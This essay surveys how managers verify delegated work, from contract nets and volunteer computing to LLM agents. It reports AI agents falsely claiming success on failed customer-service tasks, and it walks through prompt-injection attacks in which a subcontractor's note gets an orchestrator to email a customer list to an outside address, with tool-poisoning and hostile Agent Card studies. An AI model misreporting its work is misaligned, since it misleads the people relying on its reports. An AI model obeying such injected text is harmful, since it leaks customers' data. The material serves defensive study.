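A contractor that finishes a job may still have done it badly. In Smith's contract net, a manager replaces a contractor that stops responding but accepts whatever a responsive one reports. Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, notes that benevolent contractors needed no incentive to do their best. A self-interested contractor can save money by skimping, for example by using a cheaper model, and a malicious one can return a false result.

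### Paying for effort the manager cannot see

Three years earlier, Kraus's *Agents Contracting Tasks in Non-Collaborative Environments* had borrowed a remedy from economics for contractors that skimp. A manager is often too busy or too far away to watch its contractor, so it bases the payment on the outcome. When the outcome depends only on effort, the manager can offer a forcing contract, which pays a fixed reward for the required outcome and nothing for anything less.

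In Kraus's 1996 example, one company's cleaning robot (the manager) asks another company's robot (the contractor) to collect garbage for it. The contractor can choose effort level 1, 2 or 3. It values a reward *r* for effort *e* at 17 − 10/*r* − 2*e*, and it values its alternative, maintenance work, at 10. To get effort level 2, the manager must offer a reward that makes these values equal. Solving 17 − 10/*r* − 4 = 10 gives *r* = 3⅓. The same calculation gives a reward of 2 for level 1 and 10 for level 3. The manager does best with level 2, since level 3 would triple the reward, so it offers 3⅓ for the amount of garbage collected at level 2.

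The outcome often depends on luck as well. A robot may work hard and still collect little if the garbage is widely scattered. If neither side minds risk, the best contract usually lets the manager keep a fixed amount and gives the contractor the rest. Suppose a good result is worth 10 to the manager and a poor one 8. Careful work costs the contractor 2 and gives a good result 90% of the time, while careless work costs 1 and gives a good result 20% of the time. The contractor could earn 1 elsewhere.

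| Payment | Contractor's expected profit if careful | Contractor's expected profit if careless | Manager's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 8.4 − 3 = 5.4 |
| Everything above 6.8 | 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 − 2 = 1 | 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.6 | 6.8 |

A flat fee makes careless work more profitable. A contract that makes the contractor bear the loss from its own carelessness also makes it bear losses from bad luck, so a contractor that dislikes risk will want more pay on average. If the two work together repeatedly, the manager can add up the outcomes and penalise the contractor only when the total falls well short of what the agreed effort should produce. Kraus cites a result that, with a well-chosen threshold, the manager will rarely penalise an honest contractor but will eventually catch one that keeps skimping.

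These contracts, like Porter and colleagues' payment on completion, work only if the manager can tell what the outcome is worth. A manager that orders a translation into a language it can't read needs another way to check the result.

### Voting among strangers

Volunteer computing projects had to check large amounts of work done by strangers. SETI@home, for example, used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. BOINC, the most popular platform for such projects, ran about 40 of them on more than 400,000 computers in 2007, according to *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009). Volunteers earned credits, which determined their place in public rankings. *Sabotage-tolerance and trust management in desktop grid computing* (Domingues, Sousa and Silva, 2007) reports that SETI@home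 received wrong results from faulty hardware and from users who claimed credit for work they hadn't done.

BOINC's defence is replication with voting. The server, acting as manager, sends the same task to 2*m* − 1 volunteers and accepts a result once *m* of them return it. Suppose a fraction *f* of the volunteers are bad and each returns a wrong result with probability *s*. If they fail independently and their wrong results always match, the share of wrong results that the server accepts is

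ε = Σ C(2*m* − 1, *j*) × (*fs*)^*j* × (1 − *fs*)^(2*m* − 1 − *j*), summed from *j* = *m* to 2*m* − 1,

where C(2*m* − 1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the volunteers. With 10% bad workers that always cheat and three copies of each task, two or three of the copies must be wrong for the vote to fail:

ε = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Voting thus cuts the error from 10% to 2.8%, and five copies would cut it to 0.9%. The assumption that wrong results match is pessimistic here. Two volunteers with faulty hardware will seldom return the same wrong number, so the server can usually detect a disagreement and run the task again. But extra copies require more computation, and Domingues and colleagues report that Einstein@home went from three copies to two when its tasks became more demanding.

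Colluding volunteers can make their wrong results match. In Silaghi and colleagues' model, each colluder proposes cheating with probability *s*, the other colluders working on the same task join in, and they go ahead only if they form a majority. If all bad workers try to cheat every time, the error is still 2.8%, because the formula already assumed matching results. Collusion matters more when cheating is occasional. With *s* = 0.1, it raises the error 18-fold, from 0.03% for independent cheats to 0.54%. Colluders also never lose a vote, so the server has no failed attempts to use as evidence against them.

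Silaghi and colleagues therefore have the server wait for all three results and compare voting records across many tasks. The server first identifies the volunteers that make mistakes on their own. If a volunteer outside that group loses a vote, the winners may be colluders, so the server orders more copies of the task. This worked well in simulations where most volunteers were honest, but the simulated colluders did not know about the method and did not try to evade it.

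### Tasks with known answers

Spot checks cost less than voting. The server occasionally assigns a task whose answer it already knows, and if a volunteer gets it wrong, the server discards all of that volunteer's results and blacklists it. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives an approximate upper limit on the average error,

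(1 / *qne*) × *f* / (1 − *f*),

where *q* is the share of tasks that are checks, *n* is the number of tasks each worker receives and *e* is about 2.718. With 10% bad workers, 50 tasks each and one check in every ten tasks, the limit is about 0.8%. That is lower than the 2.8% for three-way voting and adds only about 11% to the work.

The saving depends on the blacklist keeping cheats out. If a cheat can return under a new name after every ten tasks, Sarmenta's limit rises to *f* / (10*q*), which is 10% in this example, no better than having no checks. Domingues and colleagues note that most projects identified volunteers by email address, which a cheat can easily replace. Blacklisting can also remove useful workers. Silaghi and colleagues cite measurements by Kondo and colleagues in which 35% of machines returned at least one error, and excluding all of them could have removed as much as 40%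 of the computing capacity.

A volunteer that recognises a test can do the test properly and fake everything else. Early versions of SETI@home had this weakness. Mixing test tasks with real ones helps, but Domingues and colleagues knew of no efficient way to generate convincing tests automatically.

Sarmenta's most refined method combines voting with spot checks. The server estimates the probability that each result is correct from the number of matching results and the spot checks that the workers have passed. It has the task repeated until that probability reaches a chosen threshold. If 20% of workers are bad, reaching an error rate of one in a million would take more than 32 times the original work with voting alone, but about three times with this method.

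### When the workers are language models

Voting by exact match fails when honest workers give different answers, as two good translators do. Volunteer projects had a mild form of this problem because different processors can round numbers differently. They dealt with it by sending all copies of a task to machines of the same type. A manager could give all copies to the same language model, but the answers would then share the same mistakes.

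*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates the number of effective votes as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of attempts and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by one model count as about 2.6 independent attempts. Telling the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not solve the problem of correlated errors.

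Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

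Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models acting as judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs for which the right choice was known:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
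| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models formed the best panel even though their errors were the most alike. A manager should therefore not add weak models only to make a panel more diverse, but it should also not expect much from a vote among strong ones. Suppose three contractors each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, any given two are both wrong on 1% of questions, and a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.56, any given two are both wrong on 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%, of questions. The vote fails whenever those two are wrong, so its error is at least about 6%.

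Agreement among models can give false confidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time in such cases. On two of three datasets the best single judge clearly beat the panel, and on the third they were about level. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model alone scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

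Most of this evidence comes from questions with a few fixed answers, where models that are wrong will often agree because there are few wrong answers to choose from. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong answers to open-ended problems tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can get the most votes even if fewer than half of the attempts find it. This helps with a calculation, where the manager can see which answers match, but for a market report the manager needs some way to decide whether two reports agree.

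### Judges that believe the contractor

Managers often have another language model check the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the risk as the probability that the contractor is wrong multiplied by the probability that the judge accepts a wrong result. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't determine the second probability. A judge that errs on 10% of tasks would miss 10% of the contractor's mistakes if its errors were independent of the contractor's, but about 60% if the two had a correlation of 0.56. Kim and colleagues observed the same effect in judges that overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A judge helps most when it reads evidence that the contractor did not use.

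Judges also tend to trust confident wording. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. When agents failed a task, they still claimed success in 45% of airline conversations and 48% of retail ones, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they did so in only 3% of failed conversations, though other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

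Advani then tested how well five models, acting as judges, could tell these false successes from real ones, and scored them by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when given the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83. If a person could review only 10% of the conversations, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would find 13%.

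The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. The classifier does not protect against a malicious contractor either. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20–25% of the verdicts changed for both the classifier and the judges. A contractor can also include instructions to the judge in its result.

A program that inspects the outcome directly is harder to manipulate than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A hard-coded checker that read the state of the application agreed with people on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge agreed on 95. However, someone has to write a checker for each kind of task, and the manager needs access to the system the contractor was supposed to change.

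### One bad agent in a team

An error that passes one check may become harder to find later. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first step. In one case, the second agent calculated a growth rate from a false cost of $71.2 billion, the third wrote an account of supply problems based on that rate, and the reviewer praised the report for its sound reasoning.

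Without checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks after each handover reduced it to 16.2%. The design of this comparison favours early checks, because no agent came after the final check to correct what it found. The handover checks also used reference data that a manager may not have, and agents often dropped a disputed figure instead of correcting it. In a separate, more convincing test, GPT-4o without the filings flagged 72.0% of the false figures after the first step but only 50.9% in the final report.

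A malicious agent does the most damage when a manager gives it whole tasks. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five small specialist models. Average performance fell by as much as 35% when a router assigned each question to a single model, but by at most 4.8% when the models debated their answers. When an outside model scored the agents' first answers and excluded the worst, the systems recovered about 95% of their original performance on average.

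The team's structure also affects how much harm faulty agents do, for similar reasons. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports that they reduced performance by 23.7% in a chain, 10.5% in a team of equals and 5.5% in a hierarchy, where a higher-level agent saw several answers to the same question.

Some experiments found much greater resilience. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that LLM agents still performed well with six of seven agents malicious, whereas traditional agents failed after two or three. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams withstood random failures better as they gained agents and connections. A likely reason is that an agent working on the same question as the others can recognise a bad answer and keep its own. The writer in Singh and Pawar's chain could not do this because it never saw the filings.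 Adding agents does not always help. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but better evidence did.

### Acceptance in A2A and agent frameworks

A2A does not require any check before a client accepts a result. It has no task state for recording that the client has accepted or disputed the work, and a client that finds a mistake in a completed task has to start a new task. Singh and Pawar describe a similar gap in chains built with the popular frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, where each agent receives only the previous agent's text, with no record of its sources. Developers can add checks, as Singh and Pawar did.

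Volunteer computing also had a way to check how a worker got its result. The worker saved its state at intervals and sent the server a hash of each saved state. The server then picked one interval at random, repeated that part of the work and compared hashes. An A2A client can't do this, because it can't see a remote agent's internal state. Even with access to the agent's model, the client would have to reproduce the output exactly, which is difficult when the output is partly random. A match would prove that the contractor had run the agreed model, but the model could still be wrong.

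Third-party validation tests the result instead. ERC-8004 has a registry for such checks, but somebody still has to carry them out. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes a system that picks out the claims in finished work, turns them into tests, runs them and issues a certificate with the evidence. On 445 completed command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the strongest LLM judge in the comparison. In one case the benchmark had accepted a faulty program, and the certificate included a test the program failed. A client can rerun such a test without trusting the verifier's opinion, but would still have to notice any claim the verifier missed.

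A2A lacks the defences used in volunteer computing, and researchers on LLM agents are reinventing them. Kohli traces voting to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 and to work on crowdsourcing, and Singh and Pawar compare their checks with research on detecting language models' false statements. Neither literature review mentions volunteer computing. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which amounts to Sarmenta's spot check applied to the judge instead of the worker.

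## Messages that carry instructions

A bad result can mislead a manager into accepting poor work. When the manager is a language model, a result can also contain a sentence that the model follows as an instruction, such as a request to forward a file. This is called prompt injection, where a model treats text in its input as an instruction although it should treat it only as data. Task descriptions, bids and Agent Cards can all carry such text.

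### Slots and sentences

The contract net left little room for data in a message to act as instructions. In CNET, Smith's simulator, the contents of each slot followed a fixed grammar of objects, attributes and values. When node 25 read that node 42 had a sensor named S1 of type S, its software could treat this only as a claim about a sensor. A false claim could lead node 25 to choose the wrong contractor, but no wording in that slot could make it drop its other contracts.

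A language model's input has no such slots. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that system instructions, user requests and tool outputs reach the model as one continuous sequence, divided only by markers. The model processes it all the same way and tends to follow instructions whatever their source. A2A keeps task states, artifacts and card fields in separate parts of a message, but the separation ends when the client's software copies their text into the model's input.

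### Code in an award

Messages that change what their recipient does are older than language models. Smith's nodes could send one another procedures (pieces of code). A bidder that lacked a signal-processing routine could request it in its bid, and the manager would send it with the award. This worked for anything that could be sent in a message, but not for hardware such as a sensor. A node that met an unfamiliar type of task could request all the procedures for handling it, including those that rank announcements. This let idle nodes take on new work and new nodes join without much preloaded software.

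Smith describes no check on the code, so a malicious manager could take over an honest contractor by enclosing a harmful procedure with an award. But a node normally received a procedure because it had requested one, and the procedure arrived in a known slot. A cautious designer could have made the node inspect or isolate the contents of that slot. By contrast, an LLM manager has no way to identify in advance which sentence of a translation will work as an instruction.

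### Mobile agents

In the 1990s, researchers let whole programs travel. A mobile agent stops running on one computer, moves to another with its code and data, and resumes there, for instance to collect prices from several shops. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a review for the US standards institute NIST, considered both agents that attack their hosts and hosts that attack their agents. Hosts had several defences:

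- Sandboxing confines a program to its own part of memory and controls its access to everything else. A related method screens an agent's script and removes harmful commands, such as one that runs an arbitrary string of data as a program.
- Signed code shows who wrote or approved a program and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the program is safe, although many users had come to treat a signature that way.
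- Proof-carrying code comes with a formal proof that it obeys the host's safety rules, so the host need not trust the author. Nobody had a standard way to write the rules, and the proofs were hard to generate and could be very long.
- Limited authority means that the host grants an agent only certain privileges. In one scheme, the host first checks the agent's data against conditions signed by its author and owner. The scheme's developers admitted that such checks may not distinguish normal results from deceptive ones.

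Protecting an agent from its host was harder, because the host runs the program and can read or change any of it. Most methods could only detect tampering. For example, an agent could seal each shop's price with a one-time key and destroy the key before moving on, so that the next host could not alter the price unnoticed. Hosts could also sign a record of the agent's route, which let a later host refuse an agent that had visited a machine it distrusted. That host had to check more signatures as the route grew longer.

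LLM contractors mostly stay on their providers' servers and exchange text, so a host is less likely to rewrite a manager's program. But the problem of hostile code has returned and is now harder to solve. Designers can remove the command that runs data as a program from a script interpreter, but they can't do the same for a language model because it has to interpret text to do its work.

### A chain of three agents

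Suppose a carmaker's orchestrator needs a recall notice translated into Polish. It has permission to read the customer database and send email, because it will later email the notice to customers. It sends the draft to a translation agency's agent, which subcontracts the job to a freelancer's agent. The freelancer's agent has no access to the carmaker's systems.

The freelancer's agent returns a good translation, followed by a note asking for the customer list to be sent to an outside address, supposedly to check the spelling of names. The agency's agent passes on the whole text. The orchestrator treats the note as part of the job and emails the list. The freelancer's agent had no permissions, but it got the list sent through the orchestrator, which had them, and no agent did anything its permissions forbade.

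The carmaker would also have trouble finding out what happened. The orchestrator deals only with the agency, so the orchestrator's log shows a message from the agency, and the freelancer's part appears only in the agency's own log. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, add that ordinary software can label data from an untrusted source and follow the label through a program, but a language model loses the label because it blends its inputs as it processes them.

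### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar failure from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file for the output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

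According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not indicate which it meant to use. Tymshare first let programs choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, and had none for the billing file.

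Capabilities solve only part of the orchestrator's problem. The freelancer's agent cannot supply a capability for the customer list, but the orchestrator already holds one because it needs the list to mail the notice. The compiler's fixed code would have used its capability for the statistics file only to write statistics, whereas the orchestrator's model decides how to use the customer list after reading the note, so the note can influence that decision.

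Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks. It related this to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions. An orchestrator can come close to meeting that condition if the model that reads contractors' text holds no sensitive capabilities.

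### How often agents obey other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware on the computers they ran on. A direct request worked on 17 models, and instructions hidden in a retrieved document worked on 15. All 18 carried out the same commands when another agent passed them on, so some models accepted a command from another agent after refusing it from a user or a document. These figures count the models that the attacks could compromise, not how often a single attempt succeeds, and the models date from mid-2025.

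*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that subagents in many systems carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently, and that a compromised subagent can pass malicious instructions to the orchestrator or to other subagents. It also reports an experiment in which a single doctored image, relayed from agent to agent, compromised more than a million agents. The attacker needed no access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent passed the attack on in its normal messages.

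Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. Although the agents' system prompts told them to reject unauthorised requests, attacks succeeded 43% of the time through tool outputs, 31% through other agents' messages and 19% when they came directly from the user. The models are old and the figures are worst cases, but the results suggest that a system can be more vulnerable to attacks through its tools and other agents than to attacks by its users.

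### Hostile cards and tool descriptions

An Agent Card can contain exaggerated claims that persuade a model, but it can also contain instructions to the orchestrator or to the software that screens cards. Such cards seem to be rare so far. Two people reviewed the 310 public cards collected for *We Have All the Cards* and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card's description contained an instruction for models to recommend its agent first for cryptocurrency analysis.

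The study's screening method gives the card to a separate model with no tools or memory. An injection can still cause a wrong verdict, but it cannot make the judge take any action. On 600 real cards with attacks added, the strongest judge caught 97.0%, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% of unaltered cards. The 310 original cards were harder to classify. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards, so a client that used it would turn away many honest providers.

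MCP tool descriptions can carry instructions too. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 9,720 tests combining 12 ways of running agents, 18 models and 45 attacks, with a malicious server connected alongside an honest one. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. In most of these successes, the evidence showed only that the agent had called the attacker's tool. Secrets verifiably reached the attacker in 12.1% of the successes, or just under 3% of all tests.

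The attacks' success rate depended mainly on the model, ranging from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. None of the 12 frameworks deliberately defended against these attacks. Nine had success rates between 23% and 26%, and two others did better by accident, one because it rejected tools with duplicate names. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the injection in words and then carried it out. A scanner that looked for suspicious patterns rejected only 20 of the 45 attacks, along with 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, which rejected all of them.

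### The Trust Paradox study

An agent can also give away too much when nobody is attacking it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 interaction chains across 19 scenarios. In each, one agent held sensitive information and another asked it for help. A project manager's agent might need a team's total payroll, for example, so a reply with names and individual salaries would disclose too much. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often it revealed more than the task required. With the AgentScope framework, the results were:

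| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues describe a paradox in which trust helps agents cooperate but also makes them leak information. Their experiment supports the claim about leaks better than the claim about cooperation. However, the design partly produces the trend in leaks, because the trust setting itself changed how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The evidence on cooperation is doubtful because the task success rates that the paper quotes for Llama-3-8B are the same three numbers as its disclosure rates.

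Openly malicious requests, such as impersonation, led to excessive disclosure in 20% of cases, compared with 41% for urgent or out-of-scope requests. A filter that looks for signs of attack would miss many of the urgent or out-of-scope requests.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences, both of which required extra messages and time. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents cut Llama-3-8B's disclosure rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, and adding a supervising agent cut it to 36%. But splitting raised the rate at low trust from 5% to 15%, because the researchers counted some of the extra messages as slight disclosures.

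### Keeping data apart from instructions

Developers can train a model to give its system prompt and its user's request more weight than other text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this training reduces injection but does not eliminate it. *ATrust* (2026) goes further. It starts from the user's request and admits outside content only as far as the task needs it. It consistently suppressed attacks on two benchmarks, and in most settings agents under attack completed more of their tasks. In the recall example, it should exclude the note about the customer list because the user asked only for a translation. It would have more trouble with a false instruction that resembled part of the job, such as a changed delivery address for the notice.

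Typed messages prevent injection when the content fits into fixed fields. If the agency's bid can contain only a price, a date and a language code, it cannot include a note with instructions. A translation doesn't fit into such fields, but the orchestrator's model does not have to read it, because ordinary code can save the returned file and attach it to the mailing. A second model, without access to email or customer data, then has to judge the translation.

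Paul and Nandy measured four defences separately and together. Their boundary checks compared each message with an expected format, limited its length and used a classifier to look for instructions. The table gives the success rate of attacks by route, where "orchestrator" means attacks that disrupt how it assigns tasks, combines results or stops work:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Agents' messages | Orchestrator |
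|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The defences added only 225 milliseconds on a job of 4.8 seconds, and the classifier's false alarm rate was only 2.3%. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to leading defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

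Paul and Nandy explain the result for signed messages by saying that injected text cannot forge a signature. That is true of a message that pretends to come from another agent, but the freelancer's agent does not need to forge anything. It can sign its translation and note with its own key, and the agency can sign the result it passes on. Boundary checks would be more likely to catch the note, but in this test they made no difference to attacks through agents' messages, even though they covered those messages.

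### Permissions that shrink along the chain

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its job requires. In the recall example, the carmaker could let the agency's agent read only the draft, and only until Friday. The agency could then pass on to the freelancer's agent permission to read only the part that needs translating. If that agent turned hostile, it could leak that text but not open other files. Paul and Nandy's limits on tool access blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role and added no runtime delay.

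This protects what the carmaker hands down the chain, but the note travels up the chain to the orchestrator, which has the most authority. The orchestrator therefore needs limits too. The carmaker could split it into one agent that reads contractors' results and another that mails approved files to customers. Such limits hold whatever the model decides, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that they make agents less flexible. An orchestrator that can't read the customer list can't answer a translator's legitimate question about how customers spell their names.

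### Authenticated delegation

A signed delegation chain shows who asked whom to do what, and with which permissions. If the agency's agent passed such a chain upwards, the carmaker's software could detect that the request for the customer list came from a subcontractor authorised only to translate. Ordinary code could then reject the request without involving the model. Like the signed route of a mobile agent, the chain takes more work to check as it gets longer. It also requires every agent to sign its part accurately and every company to recognise the others' keys. Ko and colleagues note that agents from different organisations often lack a common authority for this.

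An injection can lead to a valid authorisation. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tests agents that control a web browser. In the test, text on a page directs the agent to a consent screen, where one button gives an outside program access to the user's account, which the user's task never mentioned. The service asks for no further confirmation, so if the agent clicks the button, the service treats the approval as the user's own. Requiring a person to confirm each new permission would stop the agent from granting access on its own, but it would slow the work, and people may approve requests without reading them.

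### What A2A and MCP specify

AGNTCY explains that an Agent Card in A2A 1.0 can state which permissions each skill requires. A2A Protocol's release notes list new support for mutual TLS, in which client and server both prove their identities. Optional extensions must not bypass an agent's main security controls, and clients should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted. The Agentic AI Foundation advises treating cards as untrusted too, because their text enters a model's input and tells the client where to send work. However, *We Have All the Cards* finds no binding guidance in A2A on how to judge a correctly formatted card.

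MCP defines each tool's inputs with a schema, but the tool's description is free text of any length, which frameworks copy unchanged into the model's input. Many remote MCP servers also lack authentication, including about 41% of the 7,973 in a survey that Shaikh and Montaruli cite.

A2A borrows authentication and limited permissions from web security, but it does not require that subcontractors get narrower permissions than the contractor that hired them, or that contractors tell their clients who else worked on a result. Both protocols lack the protection that typed slots gave the contract net, because their typed fields can contain free text that reaches the model.

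Researchers and practitioners know some of the older work. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) retells Hardy's story and recommends capabilities for agents. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a study of how one injection spreads through a network of agents, traces least privilege to Saltzer and Schroeder. Shaikh and Montaruli include the confused deputy among their 25 kinds of attack, but credit it to a benchmark for LLM agents instead of to Hardy. Neither their literature review nor Paul and Nandy's mentions mobile agents.

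## Reputation

A manager that hires contractors repeatedly can judge them by how earlier jobs went, which is better evidence than the claims in their bids. Contractors also risk damaging their records if they do a job badly. But most records are short, and a contractor that knows how a manager scores it can adjust its behavior to suit the scoring method.

### Turning a record into a score

A contractor that has done two jobs well has a success rate of 100%, but two jobs are weak evidence. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, use a standard statistical correction. The manager starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates these probabilities after each job. The result is a beta distribution, whose average is the contractor's score:

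trust = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

Two successes in two jobs give a score of 3/4, and eight successes in ten jobs give 9/12, so both scores are 0.75. To distinguish such cases, TRAVOS calculates a confidence, the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is about 34% after two jobs and 58% after ten.

A contractor with 2 successes in 12 jobs scores 0.21, while a contractor with no record scores 0.5. The first contractor would therefore raise its score by registering again under a new name.

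A score of this kind records how often a contractor failed but not why. Researchers simulated a contract net in which some managers chose contractors at random, some relied only on past performance, and some used a "cognitive" model that also covered the contractor's abilities and motivation and the effect of its surroundings on the work. Managers using the cognitive model did best, presumably because conditions changed during the simulation and a past failure might have had a temporary cause. An A2A client would have trouble using such a model because the client can't inspect a remote agent's internals.

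### Learning from other agents

When a TRAVOS manager's confidence is too low, it asks other agents, called witnesses, for their counts of successes and failures and adds these to its own. This works if witnesses are honest and the contractor treats all its clients alike. A single dishonest witness can change the score a lot by reporting large counts. For example, if a contractor scores 0.66 on about 800 jobs, a witness that falsely claims to have seen 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures pulls the score down to 0.51.

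Teacy and colleagues therefore have the manager compare each witness's past opinions with what happened afterwards. Suppose a witness rates a contractor at 0.9. The manager looks up earlier cases in which this witness gave a rating between 0.8 and 1, and counts how many of those jobs succeeded. If 2 of 10 did, the manager practically ignores the new opinion. Even if 9 of 10 did, the formula gives only a 68% probability that the opinion is accurate, so the manager moves the opinion part of the way towards the estimate it would use if it had no information.

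A test with 20 witnesses and 101 contractors, whose true success rates ranged from 0 to 1, compared TRAVOS with the older Beta Reputation System. The Beta system discards opinions far from the average, so it needs an honest majority. When half or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS estimated the success rates at least as well as the Beta system, and it improved as the manager gained experience with the witnesses. When every witness lied, both systems did worse than a manager that assumed 0.5 for every contractor. Experience with witnesses also takes time to build up. When half of the witnesses lied and the manager had only ten past encounters with each, listening to them was for a while worse than ignoring them.

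Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, describe FIRE, a system that combines four kinds of evidence: the manager's own experience, witness reports, rules about roles (for example, trusting agents with the same owner) and references that a contractor carries from former clients. FIRE takes a weighted average of ratings between −1 and 1, in which older ratings count for less. In their tests, a rating lost half its weight every five rounds.

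References are useful because the manager does not have to search for witnesses. In a simulated market where a job could bring a client anything from −10 to 10, clients that used references gained an average of 5.02 from their fifth job, compared with 0.40 for clients that relied on their own experience and witnesses. FIRE also kept working when contractors changed their behaviour during the simulation. However, Huynh and colleagues assumed that all ratings were honest. They acknowledge that a real contractor would show only its best references. It could also sign some itself under false names.

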